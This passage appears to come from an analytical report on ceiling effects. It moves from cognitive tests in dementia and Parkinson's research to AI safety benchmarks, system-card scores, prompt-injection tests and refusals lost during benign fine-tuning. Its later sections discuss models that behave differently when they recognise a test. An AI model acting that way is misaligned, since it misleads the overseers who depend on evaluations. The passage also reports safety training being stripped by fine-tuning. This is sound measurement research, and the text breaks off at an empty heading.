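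The Tobit growth model estimated the total change as 5.00 under every ceiling, with shares of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and a correlation of at most 0.03. Its estimates of the change were only slightly less precise under the lowest ceiling, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.16, compared with 0.14 when there was no ceiling.

This success depends on two assumptions that Wang and colleagues point out. First, the analyst must know where the ceiling is. That is easy for a memory test with a maximum score, but harder for a safety benchmark where judge error creates a false ceiling. Second, the true scores must follow the distribution the analyst specified. They did in the simulation because the researchers drew them from normal distributions. With real data, the analyst can't see the true scores beyond the ceiling and so can't check the assumption where it matters most.

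Wang and colleagues also applied both models to real data from 608 people aged 19 to 97, who heard the same list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could after each reading. By the fourth trial, 44% of those under 40 had reached the maximum score, compared with 16% of those aged 60 or over. The ordinary growth model estimated that the youngest group had learned the least, gaining 3.57 words, while the oldest group gained 3.81. The Tobit model reversed the order, estimating gains of 4.30 words for the youngest group and 3.96 for the oldest.

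The reversal is in the expected direction, and it shows how easily an ordinary analysis could lead researchers to conclude that young adults are slow learners. It is less certain that young adults really learned more. The gap of 0.34 words has a standard error of roughly 0.24, so the data are also compatible with no difference between the ages.

### Why a percentage needs a different correction

In the simulation, the score rose one point for each point of true ability until it reached a hard ceiling of 13. A percentage score instead loses sensitivity gradually, as in the worked example, so it can understate a fall even when neither the earlier nor the later score is at a limit.

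A Tobit model would correct very little of this, because it adjusts only scores of exactly 100%, which are already rare in the worked example by θ = 3. From there on, it would leave the growing falls toward the middle of the scale uncorrected, so its estimates would show an accelerating decline. The word-list scores probably have the same problem, since going from 10 words to 11 may take more improvement than going from 5 to 6. If so, even the Tobit estimate understates how much the younger people learned.

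Dementia researchers call this uneven sensitivity curvilinearity. Their standard example is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a screening test scored from 0 to 30 on which healthy people should answer everything correctly. In a biostatistics master's thesis, *Prise en compte de la curvilinéarité des tests psychométriques*, Philipps (2012) notes that a drop from 30 to 29 represents a much larger cognitive loss than a drop from 12 to 11.

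Researchers usually analyze such scores with a linear mixed model, which fits a trend for the group and lets individuals deviate from it. The model assumes that a risk factor has the same effect on the score at every score level. In *Misuse of the linear mixed model when evaluating risk factors*, Proust-Lima, Dartigues and Jacqmin-Gadda (2011) tested the consequences by simulation, alongside data on four cognitive tests from a long-running French study of aging. For some tests, the model produced a "dramatically inflated" rate of false positives, meaning links between risk factors and decline that did not exist. Philipps cites false positive rates of up to 90% for linear models on MMSE data, compared with 5% for a sound test at the usual significance threshold.

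Proust-Lima and colleagues single out one mistake, in which a factor that affects only people's level appears to affect how fast they change. In the worked example, suppose that people with more schooling start at θ = 4, people with less start at θ = 2, and both groups lose one logit per step. After two steps, the first group's expected score has fallen by 10 points, from 98.2 to 88.1, and the second group's by 38, from 88.1 to 50.0. A linear model would estimate that schooling slowed the decline, although it made no difference to the rate on the latent scale. A larger sample makes this error more likely, because the difference between the falls in score is real and easier to detect with more data.

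Researchers risk the same error when they test whether larger language models, or models from a particular developer, better resist fine-tuning damage, if those models also start with higher safety scores.

A ceiling can also make differences between people appear to grow with age. For *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* (2015), Green, Shafto and colleagues tested 2,680 adults aged 18 and over. MMSE scores varied more among older people, which the researchers attributed to younger people clustering at the top of the scale. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the ceiling of 13 also reduced the variance of scores on the last occasion, from 7.2 to 3.0.

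### Estimating the curve from the data

Proust-Lima and colleagues recommend models that include the test's uneven sensitivity. In the version that Philipps describes, an increasing curve H converts each score into a position on a latent scale:

H(score) = latent level + noise

A linear mixed model then describes how the latent level changes with time and risk factors. Estimating the curve and the trend together lets the curve stretch the parts of the scale where the test is insensitive. Unlike a Tobit model, this approach handles gradual compression as well as scores at the limit.

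The result still depends on assumptions about the latent scale. The method estimates the curve that makes the assumed trend, with normally distributed variation, fit the scores best. If the analyst assumes a straight line, the fitted scale will make the decline as close to straight as the data allow. A good fit alone therefore can't establish that the decline was steady, for the same reason that logits can't.

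Philipps also tried to produce a single correction for the MMSE that any study could apply before an ordinary analysis. Within one population, the curves hardly depended on the details of the model, but they varied more between populations. The fixed correction worked fairly well in general-population cohorts, where it improved on the usual methods, but seemed less suitable for people who already had dementia. Spagliardi and colleagues warn of a similar limitation with safety prompts, whose difficulties depend on the group of models in the fit.

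Several tests together can cover a wider range than any one of them. *Sensitivity of four psychometric tests to measure cognitive changes* models each test as a noisy, nonlinear transformation of one shared factor, so that the tests' sensitivities can be compared on a common scale. In *Dynamic reciprocal relationships between cognitive and functional declines*, Carles, Taddé and colleagues (2021) linked four tests to one latent level in a study of 297 older people, some healthy and some with dementia. The estimated curves confirmed a ceiling effect in the MMSE and a floor effect in a timed test of mental flexibility. A person near the top of the MMSE could therefore still show a loss on the timed test.

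### Adults with Down syndrome

A study of adults with Down syndrome, who are almost certain to decline cognitively, shows a floor effect. They have an extra copy of a gene involved in Alzheimer's disease, and more than 95% develop dementia by the end of their sixties. Videla, Benejam and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Clinical and Cognitive Changes Along the Alzheimer Disease Continuum*, followed 632 of these adults in Barcelona and gave 433 of them repeated cognitive tests. The tests included the CAMCOG-DS, a broad battery scored out of 109, and a memory test scored out of 36, in which people recall items without hints.

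The table gives the difference in yearly change between each group and people without symptoms, in points.

| Group | CAMCOG-DS | Recall test |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms at first, later diagnosed | −2.00 | −1.72 |
| Early symptoms, not yet dementia | −6.29 | −1.71 |
| Dementia | −8.19 | −1.69 |

CAMCOG-DS scores fall faster with each stage of the disease. Someone who used only the recall test would conclude that memory declines at the same rate from before the first symptoms through to dementia.

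Differences in how far scores could still fall probably explain much of the contrast. At the start of the study, people with early symptoms averaged 8.8 out of 36 on the recall test, and people with dementia averaged 4.1. Videla and colleagues found no further decline among people who started below about 10 to 15 points, so the average person with early symptoms was already in the range where the test stopped showing decline. On the CAMCOG-DS, the yearly decline did not depend on the starting score.

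The figures in the table show each group's change relative to a comparison group, not its own rate of decline. If people with dementia lost 1.69 points a year from an average of 4.1, they would reach zero in under two and a half years, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that low scorers stopped declining. Part of the difference probably comes from the comparison group, where many younger people without symptoms improved on the recall test during the first two years, apparently through practice. Their improvement widens the gap even if the dementia group's score barely changes.

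The two tests also measure different things. Memory tends to fail early in Alzheimer's disease, so memory loss might slow while language and other abilities decline faster. The recall test alone can't rule this out. Missing data make the later stages even harder to judge. Many people with symptoms could not complete the tests at later visits, and the researchers excluded people with severe intellectual disability from the cognitive analysis because they score at the floor from the start.

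The recall test was still the more sensitive one early on. It showed a significant decline in symptom-free people from the age of 40, while the CAMCOG-DS showed one from 45. For people who later received a diagnosis, the 1.72-point difference on the recall test is about 5% of its scale, while the 2.00-point difference on the CAMCOG-DS is about 2%. *Analyzing large Alzheimer's disease cognitive datasets* (Bellio, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off across dementia research. The ADAS-Cog test, for instance, is common in studies of mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease but most informative about people with moderate impairment. A researcher who wants to follow the whole disease needs both kinds of test, much as a safety tester needs both hard and easy prompts.

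### Naming and processing speed in Parkinson's disease

Lin and Grewal (2026), in *Measurement fidelity, not model complexity, governs individual cognitive trajectory prediction*, encountered a ceiling effect when they tried to predict which people with Parkinson's disease would decline fastest. Their main data came from 1,018 recently diagnosed people who had taken the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a short screening test, at three or more visits. On its naming task, scored from 0 to 3, 94% of scores were at the maximum, as were around 90% on each of two of the other six parts. The same people also took the Symbol Digit Modalities Test, which measures processing speed on a scale from 0 to 110, and none of their scores was at the maximum.

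The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's scores over time, split people into fast and slow decliners, and tried to predict each person's group from measurements taken at the start. They judged the predictions by the probability of ranking a random fast decliner above a random slow one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.596 when they used the MoCA to define fast decline and 0.725 when they used the processing-speed test. Both predictions used the same starting measurements and method.

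The MoCA figure combines the slopes from all seven parts of the test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the naming ceiling. Naming also has only four possible scores, which would make slow change hard to detect even without a ceiling, and Parkinson's disease may affect processing speed more predictably. In a separate group of 523 patients, a story-recall test gave 0.684 and the MMSE gave 0.648. That difference is in the same direction but is smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data.

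The fit of the straight lines provides more direct evidence. In the parts of the MoCA with severe ceilings, time explained almost none of the variation in a person's scores, compared with 20% to 34% in the tests without a ceiling. Lin and Grewal also report that the fit on the MoCA worsened as people made more visits, and conclude that extra visits add more noise than signal. The worsening fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because a line fits three points better than twelve even when the scores are random.

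The naming scores don't show whether early Parkinson's disease leaves naming intact or the task is too easy to detect a loss. The processing-speed test doesn't show this either, since speed may decline while naming stays intact. Finding out would require giving the same people a harder naming test over the same years.

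## Safety scores across successive frontier models

When an AI developer's safety scores stay near 100% from one release to the next, the newer models may be as safe as the older ones, or the test may be too easy to reveal a decline in safety. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are useful here because they give margins of error and list several older models beside each new one.

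### Five Claude models on single requests

Anthropic's main safety test consists of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic calls the safety score the harmless response rate and reports it both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on Claude.ai, its consumer service. The table lists five models, oldest first. The scores for Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5, and the rest come from the September card for Fable 5.1.

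| Model | Score without a system prompt | In logits | Score with the Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (± 0.13) | 3.65 | 98.79% (± 0.09) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 3.46 | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 3.37 | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 3.27 | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 2.88 | 99.53% (± 0.08) |

The cards' tables leave out the number of prompts, but the margins give a rough idea of it. They seem to be 95% intervals. On a separate election test with 300 harmful prompts, a single failure comes with a margin of 0.66 points, and the standard formula gives 0.65. For a score P with margin m, both as proportions, the formula implies this number of independent replies:

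n = P(1 − P)·(1.96/m)²

Without a system prompt, n is about 53,000 for Opus 5 but 3,600 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have collected fewer replies from Fable 5.1 or widened the margin to allow for similar prompts failing together.

Without a system prompt, the scores are far enough below the ceiling to show a decline with every release. Anthropic described Opus 5's score as "slightly below that of recent models", which is fair in percentage points. But the share of unsafe replies more than doubled from Opus 4.8 (2.54%) to Fable 5.1 (5.33%). In percentage points, the decline appears to speed up, with the score falling by 1.1 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and by 1.7 points from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1. In logits, the decline is nearly steady, with falls of 0.38 and 0.39.

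It is less clear that the models became more dangerous. Most of the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 comes from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly to see more kinds of failure, and many of the replies it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use. Strict grading keeps scores below the ceiling without new prompts, but a falling score can then reflect too much detail in well-meant advice as easily as help for someone planning harm.

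With the Claude.ai prompt, Fable 5 scored 99.54% (5.38 logits) and Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% (5.36 logits). The margin of error on the difference is about 0.23 logits either way, so the odds of an unsafe reply could have risen by 28% or fallen by 19% without the test showing a clear change. In a million such requests, a 28% rise would mean about 5,900 unsafe replies instead of 4,600. That uncertainty is fairly small for a test this close to its ceiling. A change in logits moves the percentage score very little there, but the sample of tens of thousands of replies makes up for much of the lost sensitivity.

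Smaller tests can miss large declines in safety. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to all 300 election prompts, and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, failed on one. By the 3/n rule, Fable 5's perfect score shows only that its failure rate is probably below 1%. If a model's true failure rate rose tenfold between two releases, from 0.03% to 0.3% (a loss of 2.3 logits), both releases would still get a perfect score 37% of the time.

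### The same hazards in longer conversations

In child safety, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 all scored 100% on single harmful requests, and Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 "saturated" the benchmark. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90%, with a margin of error that includes 100%. Anthropic also tests child safety in longer conversations with a simulated user. Without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 handled 89% of these conversations appropriately throughout, Fable 5 handled 88%, Opus 5 86% and Fable 5.1 84%. The four models therefore failed in 11% to 16% of the longer conversations, although they failed on almost none of the single requests.

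Those four scores have margins of error of 3 to 6 points, so the slow decline they seem to show is uncertain. The fall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 is 0.43 logits, which is smaller than its margin of about 0.54. In logits, the conversation test is less precise than the nearly saturated test of single requests, which has far more items and a margin of 0.23.

Other conversation tests showed larger losses. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 performed worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Without a system prompt, the share of appropriately handled conversations fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 on biological weapons, and from 96% to 73% on surveillance. In logits, these losses are 1.8 and 2.2, compared with 0.6 for the overall score on single requests. They are among the worst results from a range of subjects, so they overstate the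 typical change. Still, if these tests have about 160 conversations each, as Anthropic's newest one does, falls of more than 20 points are too large to be noise. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the biological weapons score fell only from 92% to 89%.

### New tests and broken series

OpenAI said in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that its standard set of disallowed requests was saturated, because its models already scored almost perfectly on it. It therefore added "Production Benchmarks", a set of harder conversations that are closer to real use. Later OpenAI system cards kept this set and cautioned that error rates on it do not represent ordinary traffic.

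Anthropic has changed its tests for several reasons. It dropped CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, because of saturation. It says it changed the surveillance conversations in the Sonnet 5 card to keep up with new threats. In July it added adversarial conversations about elections, which it had run internally for the previous couple of launches. In September it replaced its test on influence operations (coordinated campaigns using fake accounts and similar tactics). The new version has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each, covers subtler tasks such as editing copy or classifying posts, and counts partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful.

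A harder test restores the ability to tell models apart, but it breaks the series. Suppose a model scores 99% on the old test and its successor scores 85% on the new one. If all the items in each test have the same difficulty, the Rasch model puts the two results 2.9 logits apart, and

2.9 = loss of latent safety + increase in item difficulty

The scores alone don't show how much of that total comes from a harder test and how much from a change in safety. The successor may be exactly as safe as the old model on a test that is 2.9 logits harder, or it may have lost 2 logits on a test that is 0.9 logits harder. It may even have improved, if the new test is more than 2.9 logits harder. Giving the old model the new test would separate the two effects. If it scores 90%, the new items are 2.4 logits harder and the successor has lost about 0.5 logits. Anchor items carried over from the old test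 would also link the two scales, as long as the models don't all score 100% on them.

When Anthropic changes a test, it usually keeps scores comparable by running the new test on older models. On the new influence test, without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored 79% and Fable 5.1 scored 65%. Both scores come from the same scenarios and grading rules, so the change of test can't explain the difference. It could explain a difference between Fable 5.1's 65% and a score from the retired test.

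The overlap lasts for only a few releases. The September card no longer lists Opus 4.8, so anyone comparing it with Fable 5.1 has to go through models that appear in both cards. This works well for the scores without a system prompt, because Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical scores in the two cards and Sonnet 5's differs by 0.02 points.

Scores measured with the Claude.ai prompt are harder to compare between cards. Fable 5 scored 98.51% in the July card and 99.54% in the September card, a gain of 1.2 logits, which is larger than any difference between two models in that column. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to routine updates of its evaluations. Since Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 kept the same scores, Anthropic probably retested only Fable 5, perhaps with a newer system prompt. A reader who compared Fable 5's July score with Fable 5.1's September score would conclude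 that unsafe replies had dropped by two thirds, but the September card shows no change between the two models.

The way developers build hard test sets can also favor newer models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, builds a benchmark from prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads. The injections come from public contests in which people attack particular models. Anthropic notes that those models usually do worse on the benchmark because contestants often tailored their attacks to them, and it leaves them out of its comparison. The same thing can happen when a developer builds a harder test from its current model's failures. The next model will probably fail on different prompts, so it will score better on this test even if it is no safer, and a real decline could go unnoticed.

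Allowing repeated attempts makes a test harder without adding new items. With one attempt at each of Gray Swan's attacks, the safety scores were 99.4% for Fable 5, 99.6% for Opus 5 and 99.9% for Fable 5.1. With up to 15 attempts, they were 93.5%, 95.2% and 99.0%. The order is the same, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores grows from 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

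Developers also test what models could do if they tried to cause harm. A higher score on these tests means a more dangerous model, so a ceiling effect hides further increases in danger.

One example in the September card is a test of how well models run influence campaigns. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has less training against harmful behavior, so that refusals don't mask ability. The model must run a campaign of several weeks on simulated social media platforms, either to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame divisions within a country, while coping with account bans and rate limits. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score, out of 32, at the hardest level.

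| Helpful-only version | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored 5.5 and 5.0 points higher than Mythos 5. Its scores are now 2.5 and 3.5 points below the maximum, so the test cannot show another gain of that size. Anthropic states that the evaluations "appear to be saturated" and no longer clearly separate levels of ability near the Tier 2 threshold. A Tier 2 model can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build trust and change beliefs without the target noticing. Mythos 5.1's scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classifies the result as inconclusive. It cites saturation and also notes that Claude simulated the targets, so success with them may not carry over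 to real people.

The test may overstate the danger because its targets are simulated, but saturation can only hide additional ability. A score near the top is therefore a reason to treat the model as possibly past the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise. The released versions refused these tasks, so the practical risk also depends on how reliable those refusals are.

Compression near the top of a test's range can affect how people describe results well before any model gets a perfect score. In a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as a "small increase" over Mythos 5 and a "significant increase" over Opus 5. Mythos 5 is 36 percentage points ahead of Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1 is less than 10 ahead of Mythos 5. In logits, the two gaps are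 almost equal, at 1.93 and 1.86. The second gap has a margin of error of about one logit because Mythos 5.1 failed only five times, but these results are little evidence that progress is slowing.

When tests stop separating models, developers have to rely more on judgment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented the next versions in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed their system card and called the assessments against Anthropic's risk thresholds "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. On biological weapons, where scores had gone up again, he agreed that the model had not reached the next threshold but wanted to know what score would have counted. If a developer sets that score in advance, it can at least check whether its test can produce it.

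### What predicts saturation

In their study of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues also put a number on saturation. If s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and n is the number of test items, the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, calculated as if the test had only √n items. The index approaches 1 as the top models' scores converge. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9, which they call very high.

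In the September election results, for example, four of the five models scored 100% on the 300 prompts and the fifth scored 99.67%. With 300 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points, so R is 0.24 and S is 0.94. By this measure, the election test is very highly saturated.

Using √n in place of the number of items keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but a benchmark with 10,000 items then counts as having 100, which makes its standard error ten times as large. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends a good deal on using √n. The index also measures only how close together the top models' scores are, so it can be high when they all score 40%, which fits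 the paper's definition of stagnation.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of whether a benchmark was saturated. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend is not statistically significant by itself, but age still predicted saturation when the researchers analyzed all the factors together. They suggest that developers gradually optimize for any fixed target, although their data can't establish the cause. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap between models when n is larger. This pattern also fits the Claude results, where the large test could detect changes that the election test would probably miss.

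Keeping the test items private made no clear difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent it, which makes sense if developers can improve on a type of question without seeing the exact items. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

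The paper describes its benchmarks as covering knowledge and reasoning, coding, factuality, long documents, several languages and agent tasks. It doesn't mention safety benchmarks, so the results apply to safety tests only by analogy. The analogy is probably good for fixed sets of harmful requests, which developers can also optimize for, but it is weaker for tests in which an attacker keeps adapting to the model.

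### Could the models simply be safe enough?

A developer could reply that a score near 100% is the aim of safety training. Akhtar and colleagues accept that when a benchmark is valid, scores that converge near the top may show that models have mastered the task. A child safety test on which every model scores 100% does not need to be made more sensitive just because no model has failed it recently. It can still serve as an alarm, since a sudden fall to 97% would mean that something had gone badly wrong.

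This reply works only if the developer states what failure rate is low enough and then collects enough responses to show that the model is below it. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure. Few published tests are that large, and even that limit may be too loose for the most serious harms.

Harder prompts about the same hazard provide a further check, since a safe model should do well on those too. On child safety, the models without a system prompt fail this check in longer conversations. With the Claude.ai prompt, Fable 5.1 did much better, scoring 99.98% on single requests and handling every longer conversation appropriately. Its margin of error without the prompt suggests that the test used about 140 conversations, so the perfect result limits the failure rate to roughly 2%. In its discussion of prompt injection, Anthropic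 also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and fail against new ones. High scores against attackers who adapt are therefore stronger evidence than high scores against a fixed set of attacks.

A developer can also check whether a safety test detects small declines by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be slightly less safe and seeing whether the score falls. If the score stays at 99.9% even though the damage is obvious on harder prompts, it can't support a claim that the next release is no less safe. If the score does fall, a flat series of scores across releases is much better evidence of stable safety.

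None of these checks fully deals with a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses an analysis of this problem in the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 out of 10 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

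These transcripts come from a different kind of test than the harmful requests. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If awareness of being tested makes models more careful, a safety score could stay at the ceiling from release to release while behavior in ordinary use got worse. A developer could check for this by comparing failure rates on test prompts with those on similar requests from real users, or by suppressing the internal signs of awareness and rerunning the test.

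## Refusals lost during fine-tuning

Frontier models mostly score near the top of the safety scale from one release to the next, but fine-tuning can lower a model's score by most of the scale in a single experiment. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Meta's open-weight chat model Llama-3.1-8B that gave no unsafe replies to the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. After they trained it on 100 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, it gave unsafe replies to 85.7% of the requests.

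### How much damage harmless data does

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models (8 to 32 billion parameters) on five harmless datasets, producing 138 models. They tested each one on 288 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks. The attack success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it for three separate tasks and averaged the attack success rate over three benchmarks.

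Some rows of the table show models fine-tuned with LoRA, which needs less computing power than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

| Source | Model | Harmless training data | Steps | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 1,600 general instructions or coding tasks | 200 | 34–59% |
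| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 1,600 math or medical questions | 200 | 0.3–1.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 1,600 general instructions or coding tasks | 200 | 54–84% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 100 general instructions | 25 | 75% |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 5,000 math problems | 3,000 | 66% |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 5,000 sentences from film reviews | 3,000 | 6% |
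| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 10,000 coding tasks | 6,000 | 46% |

The studies use different requests and judges, so small differences between them mean little. But the results for math data are too far apart to explain this way. Math problems left Llama-3.1 almost unchanged in one study and took Llama-2 to 66% in the other. Alssum and colleagues trained for fifteen times as many steps, on a model whose only safety training was what they had given it, and either difference could explain the gap. Even in the larger study, math data raised the attack success rate of a third model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points.

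Results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with only the random seed changed, the three results typically differed by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. Near the ceiling, a difference of the same size in logits could be less than one percentage point, and many testers would overlook it.

### The shape of the decline in logits

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss of refusals for longer than most studies do. They trained models on 1,000 harmless examples built to weaken refusals, and extended some runs from 300 steps to 1,000. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of AdvBench requests that get a reply without a stock refusal phrase. They also measured a harm score, which is a language model's average rating of the replies, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful help.

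At step 1,000, the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 94%, which is a safety score of 6%, or −2.75 logits. A flat curve at that level is weak evidence that safety stopped declining, because losing another whole logit would lower the score only to 2.3%. The harm score is better evidence. It was 2.56 at step 300 and 2.47 at step 1,000, well below both its maximum of 5 and the 4.74 that the same model reached after training on openly harmful answers. It had room to rise and didn't, so the leveling-off is probably real.

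The apparent stability early in fine-tuning is harder to check because the paper plots the attack success rate at each checkpoint without giving the values. The differences that matter most are too small to see on the plot. A rise from 1% to 3% is a loss of 1.1 logits, but it looks flat on an axis from 0 to 100. In some runs, harmful compliance rose early and then partly fell back, a pattern that would also appear in logits.

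Wang, Hu and colleagues do report results at step 1,000 for another series, in which they varied the share of damaging examples in a training set of 1,000.

| Share of damaging examples | Safety score | In logits | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 2.09 | 1.33 |
| 30% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 85% | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 28% | −0.94 | 2.27 |
| 100% | 6% | −2.75 | 2.47 |

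After conversion to logits, the safety score still changes little between 30% and 50% of the training set and still falls steeply after 70%. The raw score fell by 21 points per additional tenth of the training set between 70% and 90% and by 22 points between 90% and 100%, so the decline looks steady, but in logits the rate doubled from 0.9 to 1.8 per tenth.

The harm score suggests the opposite, because its rise slows from 0.40 to 0.20 per tenth. Any reply without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, even a useless one, so the last damaging examples may have removed refusal phrases faster than they made replies more harmful.

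Cao and colleagues report that, in runs that ended with weaker refusals, the attack success rate had typically risen 9 points after 25 of the 200 steps and 22 points by the end. A model that started at 2%, which is typical of their models, would reach 11% by step 25 and 24% by the end. The first 25 steps account for 41% of that rise in percentage points, but about two thirds of it in logits. Any early period without damage therefore lasted fewer than 25 steps, and the later slowdown was stronger than it looks in percentage points. Part of that slowdown comes from the training schedule, which made updates smaller over time. The first 25 steps are an eighth of the run but account for about 22% of the summed learning rate.

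### A continuous score beside a pass-or-fail rate

A judge that labels each reply safe or unsafe gives a firm refusal and a wavering one the same label. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both a judge of this kind and a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score. They divided harmless datasets into subsets by predicted risk, trained a separate copy of a chat model on each subset, and evaluated each copy with both measures. The table shows results for five copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on subsets of the Dolly dataset.

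| Predicted risk of the training data | Safety score | In logits | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 99.64% | 5.62 | 6.00 |
| Low | 97.45% | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| Medium | 94.55% | 2.85 | 3.00 |
| High | 85.27% | 1.76 | 1.57 |
| Highest | 54.73% | 0.19 | −1.15 |

From top to bottom, the percentages fall by 2, 3, 9 and 31 points, so the decline looks slight at first and then sudden. The reward-model score, however, drops by 2.2 between the first two models, where the percentage falls by only 2 points. Converting the percentages to logits also shows a large first drop, of 2.0. The pass-or-fail data therefore already contained most of the early warning that the continuous score gave, but the percentage scale hid it. Logits are noisy this close to 100%, though. The published rates move in steps of 0.18 points, which suggests that the test had about 550 questions and that the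 safest model gave only two unsafe replies.

The reward model's scores can also distinguish between models that fail too rarely for the attack success rate to do so. Fourteen of the fine-tuned Llama-2 models had an attack success rate below 1%, but their reward-model scores ranged from 4.24 to 6.00.

The continuous score may also move first within a single run, but this is less certain because Wang, Zhang and colleagues report only the reward-model score during training. In one run with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the reward-model score fell from about 5 to 4 early on, then dropped sharply to below 1. Their finished Qwen models with the best scores, around 3.7, had attack success rates of 2.5% to 5.5%. A pass-or-fail test would therefore probably have shown little change during the first drop.

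The continuous score also has limits. Three of the fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models had the same attack success rate, 27.64%, but their reward-model scores were −1.17, −3.02 and −3.73. Two others, with rates of 76% and 77%, scored −4.76 and −1.56. These gaps may reflect real differences in severity that the rate doesn't measure, or they may reflect differences in tone and style. Scores are also hard to compare between model families. At an attack success rate of 0.36%, a Llama-3.1 model scored 3.35, while three Llama-2 models scored between 5.24 and 6.00.

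There may also be a ceiling. Wang, Zhang and colleagues moved each model's weights in a direction meant to make it safer. The scores of Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 rose, but Llama-2, which already scored above 6, did not improve consistently. They conclude that Llama-2 was already so safe that their safety training could add nothing. Alternatively, the reward model may give similar scores to all good refusals, which would hide any further improvement. Testing with harder requests would help distinguish between these explanations.

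### When most replies are already unsafe

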